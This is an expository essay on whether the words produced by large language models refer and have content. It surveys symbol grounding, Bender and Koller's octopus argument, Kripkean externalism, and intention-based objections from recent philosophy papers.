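# Reference, Content and Error Correction in Large Language Models

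## What is being asked about reference, content and grounding

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text from a very large body of text. Its output reads as if a person were writing about the world, though the program's only contact with the world may be through what people wrote. This raises the question of whether its words stand for anything. Philosophers have long asked what connects a name to the thing it names and how a physical state can be about something else, and both questions now arise for language models.

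The sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false. Axioms for the natural numbers are named after Giuseppe Peano, but Kurt Gödel proved, in 1931, that no consistent set of axioms of that kind can settle every statement of arithmetic. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic happening to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of those words, while a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing, even though a passer-by can read a sentence into their trail. If a language model prints the sentence, is the output more like the trail or the message?

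That puzzle raises four questions. Does the name "Peano" refer, that is, stand for the man? Does the sentence have content, meaning that it represents something as being the case and can be right or wrong? Is it accurate? If it isn't, could whoever or whatever produced it find that out?

For Luke's message the answers are yes, yes, no and yes, the last because he can ask his lecturer. Suppose that a printer's error puts Peano's name in place of Gödel's in an encyclopaedia. The printed name still refers to Peano and the sentence is still false, but the book cannot correct the error, though its publisher can. A corrected edition will be accurate but no better at detecting mistakes. For the ants' trail, the answer to the first question is no, because nothing in the trail could be accurate or inaccurate.

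People often confuse these questions when they talk about language models. A sentence must have content to be false, so a model's false answers are poor evidence that its words are meaningless, though some people take them as proof. Accurate answers do not show that a model could detect an inaccurate one.

### How a model learns from text

Before a model processes a passage, software splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that gives a position in a space of many dimensions. In a transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, successive layers combine each token's vector with those of other tokens in the passage, so the vector for "bank" is different beside "river" than beside "loan". The network then uses the result to compute a probability for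 every token that might come next.

In pre-training, the network makes such predictions for an enormous number of passages. The training program compares each prediction with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token more probable. For a passage of tokens w₁, w₂, … it reduces the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), whose terms are large where the network gave the actual next token a low probability. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has more than 100 billion parameters, and models of that generation learned from hundreds of billions of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in the preprint of *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the procedure is close in spirit to an old idea in linguistics, that the contexts in which a word appears are a guide to its meaning. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with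 nearby vectors.

This procedure does not check the training text against the history of mathematics. If the text contains "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the adjustment makes "Peano" a little more probable after "In 1931", just as it would for a true sentence. A model that usually prints "Gödel" there does so because most people who wrote about the proof attributed it correctly.

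Developers then fine-tune the model towards the kinds of answer they want, often by having people compare answers and then making the preferred kind more probable. In their 2026 Brains Blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière list helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy among the norms that developers train for. When the people who judge the answers know or check the facts, the facts influence the parameters through those judgements as well as through the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory of how a model's states acquire content relies heavily on this second influence.

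A text-only model, which has learned from text and runs without images, search, tools or sensors, is now a limiting case and no longer typical of what people use. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "large language model" to include networks that process images, code and tool commands. They describe an agentic system as such a model plus a "harness", a surrounding program that builds the prompts, calls the tools and returns the results to the model. Models for robots go further. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn jointly from images, language, and the robot's bodily states and movements.

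The limiting case of a text-only model is still worth studying because it isolates what text can do by itself. If the model's words refer, then reference does not require cameras or search engines, and these must be useful for something else, perhaps detecting mistakes. If the words do not refer, we need to explain which addition would supply what is missing. This is difficult because a camera's pixel values are also just numbers to the network.

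### The symbol grounding problem

These worries are older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) directed them at the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation. He defined a symbol system as one that combines arbitrary marks by explicit rules, which apply to the marks only by their shape. An outsider can systematically interpret the marks as standing for objects and strings of marks as standing for states of affairs. But this meaning depends on the outsider, much as the meaning of the words in a book depends on its readers. Harnad asked how the meaning could be intrinsic to the system.

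Harnad's example is someone who has to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words. He considers this difficult but not hopeless for an adult who already speaks another language, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something very similar, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thinks it is impossible for a learner with no first language, and he takes a purely symbolic machine to be in that situation. A longer dictionary would not help, because its definitions would still be circular.

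Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses. To tell two horses apart, a creature needs "iconic representations", analogue copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. To recognise a horse as a horse rather than a mule or donkey, it needs "categorical representations", detectors for the features that reliably separate horses from whatever resembles them. Names attach to these categories, and once there are enough of them, further words can be learned through language. Anyone who already has Y and Z can learn the word for X from a description of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". In *Vector Grounding?*, a blog post replying to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad (2023) estimates that around 1,000 words need this direct grounding. Definitions could supply the rest of the dictionary.

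A language model differs somewhat from the machine Harnad had in mind in 1990. He denied that neural networks were symbol systems and proposed them as the mechanism that might learn the sensory features. A model's vectors also aren't arbitrary in the way that marks in a dictionary are, since the distance between two vectors reflects how people use the two words. But being near other vectors doesn't by itself connect the vector for "horse" to horses, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of a "vector grounding problem". Harnad sees no new problem, because he regards vector algebra as another way of manipulating symbols by their shape. He thinks a text-only model's words are grounded for the people who read them but not for the model. He is more willing to accept that words would be grounded for a robot that could recognise and handle enough of the things it talks about, over a lifetime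 and as well as a person can.

### The octopus and the limits of form

The best-known version of the worry about language models themselves comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. It defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to evoke. Understanding is recovering i from e. The paper also defines conventional meaning as a relation C ⊆ E × S between expressions and their standing meanings, which stay constant across uses. Both relations link expressions to something outside language, because intents are usually about the world and standing meanings must allow some test for truth.

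In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O manages small talk well enough. A then sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say when A talked about ropes and nails. A may well accept this, because A supplies the interpretation. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, but O has nothing useful to send.

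Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model consist of form alone.
3. Form alone carries too little signal for a learner to recover that relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

This argument is about learning, and it depends mainly on the premise that there is too little signal. To conclude that the words in O's telegrams fail to refer, one needs the further premise that a word in a system's output refers only if the system has learned what the word stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen note in a footnote that Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and what they refer to, while they themselves ask whether the model's words bear that relation. They argue that a model's words may inherit reference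 from the training text, which challenges the further premise but not the claim about learning.

The story supports the claim about learning less well than it may seem to, because O has overheard only two people's small talk, whereas pre-training covers a large share of the internet, presumably including a good deal about bears, sticks and rope. Bender and Koller did give the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" That reply is evidence only about GPT-2, but the argument is supposed to hold for any quantity of form. Good advice from a later model would count against their prediction that a system trained only on form must fail a sufficiently sensitive test. It would not settle whether the model had learned M, because they could still reply that the reader supplies the meaning. The argument as they state it also does not cover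 a fine-tuned chatbot, because they use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings.

Bender and Koller also offer an example without islanders, in which a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. The meaning of a Java program is roughly the function from its inputs to its outputs, and without examples of those pairs, the data do seem to contain too little information for the model to learn it. English prose seems different in an important way, because people who write about building catapults also write about what happened when they fired them. Those reports are also form, so Bender and Koller can keep their position. But how much of the world's structure a learner could recover from such reports then seems to be at least partly a question for experiment, which the definitions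 can't settle in advance.

### Five senses of "grounding"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding". The 2023 preprint by Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguishes five uses of the word, including the four below. Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to a thing in the world, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both connected to the city. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to traces of perception and movement in the same mind, such as "football" to the movement of a kick, the look of the pitch and the sound of the ball. Relational grounding links words to other words, so a child who learns that bachelors are unmarried males has partly grounded "bachelor" in this sense. Communicative grounding takes place between people, as when one asks the other to repeat a garbled remark and they settle on what it meant.

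Finally, epistemic grounding links words to a store of information. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, took a patient's symptoms and searched a set of medical rules for possible blood infections. A chatbot that consults a database before answering is grounded in the same sense. This can be very useful, but the database may contain the false sentence about Peano.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue by elimination that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. A mental image of a football is another representation, so we still have to explain why it is an image of footballs. Two people who settle on a common meaning must already have thoughts with content, and database entries must get their meaning from somewhere. Logical words such as "and" may be an exception, because their meaning could consist entirely of the inferences they license. The published version of *The Vector Grounding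 Problem* (2026) keeps this conclusion. One critic, Cojocariu (2026), maintains in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that the referential sense is the relevant one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are probably unfair to Harnad when their preprint classifies his solution as sensorimotor grounding and rejects it as a link between one representation and another. When Harnad says that "apples" has direct grounding for him, he means that he can recognise and manipulate apples, an ability that connects him to the fruit itself. He too says that grounding is a connection between words and their referents, but he also requires whoever uses the words to be able to pick out the referents of enough of them. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not require this, and distinguishing senses of "grounding" will not settle whether they should.

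### Words, speakers and minds

A word's reference is distinct from a speaker's act of referring. Mandelkern and Linzen take this distinction from the philosopher Saul Kripke and consider only the reference of words. In Kripke's example from 1977, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and agree that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but the people using it are, in a legitimate sense, talking about Smith. In a language model's output, "Peano" could refer to Peano because of how people have used the name, even if nothing in the system performs an act of referring. Whether words can refer without a speaker is disputed.

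Having content, likewise, requires less than understanding and much less than consciousness. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges. They may also become active when someone looks at Kanizsa's triangle, a figure in which notched discs suggest the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn. The neurons then misrepresent, signalling an edge where there is none. On most theories, a state must be able to misrepresent in this way to have content, yet no one supposes that a neuron understands edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly claim that some states of language models have content, without claiming that the models have minds, understand language or are conscious.

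Wolfgang Stegemann objected in a comment on their post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. They could agree, since the objection has force only for someone who thinks, as Stegemann seems to, that meaning requires understanding. Harnad's complaint that a model's words mean nothing to the model is also at least partly about understanding. A person could accept it in full and still think that, when the model prints the sentence about Peano, the name refers to Peano and the sentence is false.

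## Whether a model's words inherit reference from training text

Mandelkern and Linzen describe Luke, who had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke could not tell Peano from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Yet his message about Peano is false, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask how it does, given how little Luke knows. A text-only model can learn from the same sentence, so if that sentence is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, it may be enough for the model too.

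### How people refer to things they know little about

On an older view, which Saul Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description its user associates with it. Luke's "Peano" would then refer to Gödel, who did prove the theorem, and the message would be true. Koch gives a case similar to Luke's in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). Martha, who has lived for years among an isolated people in the South Pacific, first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. If she then asks whether Obama is still alive, her question is about Obama, even though the only thing she has heard about him is false.

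Defenders of the older view can change the description to something like "whoever people around me call 'Peano'", and Koch accepts that versions of their view survive. But that description picks out Peano only because of how other people use the name, which is also the starting point of Kripke's theory.

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke described naming in two stages. First, someone fixes what a name refers to, typically in the presence of the thing, as parents do when they name a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker. A man who overhears Richard Feynman's name in a market can refer to Feynman without knowing any of his physics or being able to tell him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman. Kripke added that whoever receives the name must intend to use it for the same thing. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name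 to his pet aardvark has started a new chain.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which nobody could tell from water without chemistry. Before chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Putnam also supposed that most English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is still false, partly because such speakers rely on people who know trees to settle what "beech" covers. Philosophers call these views externalist because they make reference depend partly on history and surroundings outside the speaker.

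### From Luke to a language model

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models. Their argument comes to this:

1. A word refers to a thing because the right kind of causal and historical chain connects its use to that thing. The user needs no experience of the thing, no accurate beliefs about it and no ability to recognise it.
2. The words in a model's training text already stand in such chains, because people wrote them about things.
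3. When the model prints those words it extends the chains, as Luke does, and does not merely match their shapes by accident, as the ants do.
4. Therefore the model's words refer to what they referred to in the training text.

They argue that the forms in the training text have histories, and that these histories determine reference whether or not the user can find out about them. This is their reply to the objection that a model has access only to form and that form cannot determine reference. Like the model, Luke has no access to the history of "Peano". He wrongly thinks it leads back to the man who proved incompleteness, but his use of the name still refers to Peano.

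They are much less sure of the third premise than of the first two, and they say they make "no claim to a decisive argument" that models' words refer. Their evidence is that chatbots talk in more or less ordinary ways, which makes them look like members of our speech community. This evidence is weak by their own standards. If the ants at the picnic kept going and, by fantastic luck, spelled out a sensible reply to everything the picnickers said, they would also seem to be talking in ordinary ways, but no chain would connect their trails to Peano. The model differs from the lucky ants because human uses of "Peano" caused its output.

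Mandelkern and Linzen also consider other possible requirements for belonging to a speech community. Members might have to draw the usual inferences, such as the one from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to do this, since they learn relations between words best. Another possible requirement is that members intend to follow the community's usage. Whether models can meet it is a harder question, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

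They end with Izzy, whom someone isolates at birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and responds to his brainwaves. In time he sends messages like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people, they expect, would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and that he refers to Peano. That seems right, and it is a good reason to think that a lack of sensory contact does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who apparently wants to get out. Someone who thinks that a model's words fail to refer because the model intends nothing can agree about Izzy and not change their mind about the model. (People can also tell Izzy through the screen that he is wrong about Peano, though that bears on correction more than on reference.)

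### What training has to preserve

Koch tries to supply the third premise, and he makes the task harder by assuming that language models have no mental states and therefore no intentions. He thinks the purpose of Kripke's condition about the aardvark is continuity, since it excludes people who take over a name and knowingly use it for something else. Once people have learned a name, Koch argues, they use it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference as long as they do not decide to change it. So a newcomer to the chain needs something that keeps their later uses in line with the ones they learned from. An intention can do this in a person, and he proposes that pre-training does it in a model, because it shapes the model to use words as the training text uses them. Developers could train a system to depart from human usage, but they do not. Whether anything can stand in for an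 intention here is disputed, and *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls his strategy needlessly controversial.

If a mechanism is enough for a model's words to inherit reference, it matters what that mechanism preserves. Pre-training directly preserves facts about which words occur near which, but Twin Earth shows that these facts do not determine reference. A model trained on Twin Earth's books from before chemistry could have exactly the same parameters as one trained on ours, and on Koch's view its "water" would refer to XYZ. So the model must retain the pattern of use, and that pattern must come from text that people wrote about the thing in question. A common name such as "Peano" easily meets both requirements. If a name occurs only twice in the training text, the model may retain so little of how people used it that there is hardly any continuity.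 Koch allows for something like this when he restricts his conclusion to models with large enough and suitable training data.

Koch goes too far when he says that the design of language models makes aardvark cases impossible. A user can tell a chatbot that Napoleon is her aardvark and ask for a poem about him, and the poem will be about the aardvark. This does little harm to Koch's theory, because the user started the new chain and the model followed her. He allows that a model can pick up a name from a chat message, with a reference that lasts only for that chat. But the example means that the history of a model's words includes the prompt as well as the training text.

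Some externalists think Kripke's chains are too rigid, because names can change their reference without anyone intending it. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information its users associate with it, and Michael Devitt proposed something similar about the thoughts that lead people to use a name. Koch adapts both proposals by replacing the information with statistics about the surrounding words. A name then refers to the main source of what the writers of the training text associated with it. This makes Luke's case less clear, because the one thing he has read about "Peano" comes from something Gödel did. The reference of "Peano" is clearer for a model that has learned from thousands of pages about Peano's axioms.

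Koch then extends the argument beyond names. Kripke thought that people could fix the reference of "gold" by pointing to some samples and letting the word cover whatever is the same substance. Koch follows the philosopher Christian Nimtz in calling such words "paradigm terms". A paradigm term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to actual examples, as "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as a given sample. The examples need not be natural, so Koch counts "money" and "point guard" along with "tiger" and "electron". A model cannot point to a sample, but it doesn't have to, because people have already done so and the word passes from them to the model as a name does. If the argument works for names, it seems to work for these words too.

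### Copying without belonging to a community

The third premise may not need a speech community. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology like the printing press. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the copy of it in every later printing. If a loose page falls into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies refer to him too, even though the photocopier belongs to no community and has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference.

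Unlike a photocopier, however, a language model usually writes new sentences. To see what makes a new sentence meaningful, they consider a program that picks single words at random from human text. Each "Shakespeare" it copies still refers to Shakespeare. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because only luck put the words together. A second program takes a human sentence and replaces the name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That is false but meaningful, since the structure also came from a person. For large models, they think what matters is whether intelligible training text leads to intelligible output. Grammatical output would not be enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. Models overwhelmingly print intelligible text, and a model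 trained on gibberish would presumably print gibberish.

They do not define intelligibility, and not everyone will share the intuitions behind their verdicts on the simple programs. But the account explains the difference between the model and the lucky ants better than conversational ability does. It also helps with an objection in Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models*, which points out that models work with tokens. A tokeniser may split "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody has a history of using "lessness" to refer to anything. A photocopier works with patches of light and dark, which have no such history either, but its copies still refer as long as words reliably come out when words go in.

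### Whether history settles what a word refers to

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag attacks the first premise. He calls it "naïve externalism" to hold that a word's history alone makes it refer. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse this view, but it would let them do without the speaker intentions that Kripke requires.

His objection assumes that asking why something is so means asking why it is so rather than something else. A good answer has to cite a difference between the two. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about one in ten of them. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and José, who never had syphilis, does not, but it wouldn't explain why John has paresis and another untreated patient does not.

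The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because people on Earth have dealt with H₂O and never with XYZ. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since people have dealt with oxygen whenever they have dealt with water.

Ostertag tries several repairs on the externalist's behalf. We might defer to chemists, but chemists who say "water" in the presence of H₂O are also in the presence of oxygen. Perhaps chemists use the word only for pure samples of H₂O. But they also ask for a glass of drinking water, so the rule would have to cover only their scientific communications, and the externalist would have to explain how the rest of us defer to just those. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants warm water for a bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment may not. His example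 is a general term, but a similar problem arises for names. When Peano's parents named him, they were also in the presence of his head, so presence alone doesn't explain why the name refers to him rather than to his head.

Ostertag seems right that "because our use traces back to H₂O" explains nothing once everyone knows that our use also traces back to oxygen. This is his answer to the possible objection that a satisfactory answer to a simple "why" question need not account for every contrast that someone thinks of later.

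A better reply uses Kripke's distinction between fixing a reference and passing it on. The oxygen problem concerns how "water" came to refer to water, and anyone who thinks it does needs a solution, whatever they think of language models. The solution may involve people's interests and intentions, such as wanting something to drink, but people had those before they wrote the training text. The model only has to inherit the resulting reference, just as Luke did not have to work out why "Peano" names a man and not a head.

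This reply weakens Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which can no longer rest on causal history alone and now also depends on how reference passes to the model. Kripke required an intention at each link in the causal chain, and Ostertag doubts that models have any. But he accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to other people's usage, then their words could in principle refer. His objection is therefore stronger against the claim that causal history is enough than against Koch's claim that training can pass on reference.

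### Whether words refer at all

Baggio and Murphy reject more of the picture, and first question which words it covers. It is hard to say what the chain for "democracy" or "love" leads back to, and "here" needs a speaker with a location. Koch's paradigm terms may help with some social words, but neither he nor Mandelkern and Linzen offer an account of "here", so the objection stands. Baggio and Murphy call the externalist claim valid for names and natural kinds, which is puzzling because they go on to deny that any words refer.

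Their own view is internalist: words are instructions to the mind's systems for thought and planning, and people do the referring, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson held in 1950. They say that Luke's message and the ants' trail give the reader the same kind of data, and that the difference lies in the reader, who supposes that somebody meant something by the message. Luke's phone might have a virus, they argue, and the reader could not tell. But this seems to show only that a reader can be mistaken about whether there is a message. If the phone did have a virus, the reader would want to give up the belief that Luke had said something.

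They also ask whether anything would follow if a model learned only from photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and then wrote as well as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing would. An externalist can agree and explain why, since the trails have no history leading to Peano.

Another of Baggio and Murphy's arguments concerns two men who are chasing each other. John may be chasing James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so Baggio and Murphy conclude that such sentences reflect how people think and do not pick out events in the world. One could answer that there are two chases. Even if there is only one, it isn't clear why a difficulty about adverbs should affect whether "Peano" refers.

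Baggio and Murphy see a problem for their position. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, it is hard to say that the biography contains mistakes, and they think it very important that people can check models' output for truth. They suggest that the output is *about* whatever the same words would be about if a person had written them, so a model can still make a false statement about Peano. This agrees with the externalist that the output can be right or wrong, but describes the output as being about Peano rather than referring to him. The remaining dispute is whether the output can be right or wrong because of its own history or because of what a person would have meant by it. Mandelkern and Linzen do not seem to have answered either critique in print, though both papers thank Mandelkern for comments.

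### A name that two people share

A basketball player and a computer scientist known for his work on machine learning are both named Michael Jordan. The training text contains chains of use that lead to each of them, so something has to determine which chain a particular use of the name continues. When a person uses the name, their intention usually determines this.

Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar example, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and argue that a model can mean the fruit or the bird without intending to. In BERT, an early Google language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. An observer without access to the vectors can look at the surrounding words, or at whether the model gives the names of other birds a high probability in the same place. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the related suggestion that the context around "Paris" can activate a profile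 of the French capital or a contrast with Paris, Texas.

This gives an observer a way to find out which Jordan the name refers to, which is not quite the same as explaining what makes it refer to him. The two could be connected if the cluster reflects which passages of the training text shaped this use. But suppose a model prints "Michael Jordan won six championships and wrote influential papers on graphical models." A person who had confused the two men might write the same thing, and there may be no fact about which of them the name stands for. In their earlier preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models' reference may often be indeterminate because a model learns from many speech communities at once. They add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale.

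Another difficulty arises when a user asks about her dentist, Michael Jordan, and the model replies that he played for the Chicago Bulls. The statistics behind the reply come almost entirely from text about the basketball player, so Koch's adaptation of Evans suggests that the name refers to the player and the reply is true. It seems more natural to say that the model has made a false claim about the dentist, because the user's question introduced the name. Kripke's account handles this case better, as long as the prompt counts as a link in the chain of reference.

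### A name that the model invents

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and use that name to state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably no one had ever called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem.

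The example is slightly messier than they suggest, because the model also credited Starlight with a famous pamphlet on the rights of the third estate. That sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. If "Starlight" does refer to Robespierre, the reason can't be that he fits every part of the description.

Their second example avoids the problem of who fits best. A model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and describes it using those names. The picture did not exist when people wrote the training text. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this systematically and assume for the sake of argument that models can do it. The assumption looks safe now, since models name new variables and functions all the time when they write programs.

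Could people supply the missing connection? Lederman and Mahowald consider several places where human intentions might enter:

- Human feedback during fine-tuning might do it, but they expect that models without fine-tuning could perform the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures that no one has yet thought of. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a view of this kind. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd that the same model would then produce meaningful names for a team that built it as a chatbot and meaningless ones for a team that built it to measure the probability of sentences.
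- The user's request might do it, but they think the name would refer even if a random process had happened to produce the request.
- The reader might do it, which they consider the most promising option, though the view then has to explain why a reader cannot give meaning to shapes that the wind makes in sand.

The case of the random request is less convincing than they suggest. On their own account, a randomly assembled string of words means nothing as a whole, so the model would be answering a request that nobody had made, and it isn't obvious that "Marion Starlight" would then refer to anyone. In the actual experiment a user did make the request, and the simplest explanation may be that the user and the model introduced the name together. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, and that people could then start using the name. The words in the description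 would have inherited their reference in the ordinary way.

Lederman and Mahowald prefer to ask whether the model itself intends the name for Robespierre. It may, according to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. In their preprint, they concluded that novel reference is evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. In the abstract of the published version, they write more cautiously that interpretationists "may hold" this. Either way, if invented names refer, inheritance from training text cannot fully explain how a model's words refer.

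### A fabricated citation

Suppose a model supports a claim by citing an article that does not exist, with a plausible title, a real author and a real journal. Lederman and Mahowald's account covers part of this case, because they hold that a sentence can be intelligible and meaningful without being true. The author's name refers to the author and the journal's name to the journal, so "She published this article in that journal in 2017" is false.

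The words in the title may all be meaningful, though no chain leads from the title itself to an article, since there was never an article to start one. The title resembles "Vulcan", the name nineteenth-century astronomers gave to a planet they wrongly thought orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. When there is no article, the sentence "The article shows that the drug is safe" is false on Russell's theory of descriptions and neither true nor false on Strawson's view, but on both views it fails to report a finding.

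However, a wrong citation can still refer. The reference list in Lederman and Mahowald's preprint gives the title of Mandelkern and Linzen's paper as "Do language models refer?", leaving out "Words". The entry still refers to the paper because it came from the paper, much as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano despite his mistake. If a model prints a slightly wrong title because the real citation occurred in its training text, the externalist should say that this title refers too. If the model has put the title together from phrases that are common in the field, the title refers to nothing, even if it resembles a real one. A reader usually can't tell which has happened from the citation alone, and has to look for the article.

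## Whether reference needs a speaker with intentions

Kripke thought that people who take over a name must intend to use it for the same thing as before. Koch lets a model's training do the work of that intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that only the producer's own attitudes will do, and this leads them to a more sceptical conclusion than any of the critics so far. Their argument is short:

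1. A sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain communicative intentions, along with beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models cannot have intentions and beliefs of that kind.
3. Therefore what language models print has no literal meaning.

On this view, a model that prints "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" has, like the ants, said nothing false. Readers give the words what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning. They pretend that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence, and often learn something true that way.

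### A bat in the window

Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. Her sentence would be true if "bat" meant what her hearers think it means, so her intention seems to determine the word's meaning even when everything else favors the equipment.

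They find the same pattern in many other sentences. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the comparison is with people in general. They argue that when a model produces such a sentence, nothing determines which reading is correct.

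Sita's case shows that an intention can outweigh the context, but it leaves open whether the context can settle anything when there is no intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for Malik if the model is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. If a father types that his son is five and asks whether 130 centimetres is tall, for example, his prompt supplies the comparison. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot that replies, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They insist there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply. It is hard to see why a prompt can supply a comparison but not the sense of a word.

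Examples like these could at most show that ambiguous and context-dependent sentences lack a definite meaning, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument. Any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language. Even within English, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada. Something has to connect a particular use of a word to one set of conventions, and they think this takes a speaker with the right attitudes.

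An externalist will answer that a word's history connects it to its referent, because the model got its words from people who were using them in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's example of someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon". The owner also got the name from the community, but no longer uses it to talk about the emperor. They are right about this case, but here the owner's intention to name the aardvark breaks the chain. The example doesn't show that a chain also breaks when there is no intention at all.

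### Thick and thin intentions

The intention that reference supposedly needs could be thick or thin. A thick intention is one to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Reference can't depend on a thick intention, because if it did, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

A thin intention is an intention to use a name as others do. Luke can have one while knowing almost nothing about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say that if reference needs an intention, it must be "lightweight", little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and many speakers could not put it into words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that people may be unable to articulate it, but deny that it can be so general, because an intention to speak English does not determine which of the two kinds of bat a speaker means.

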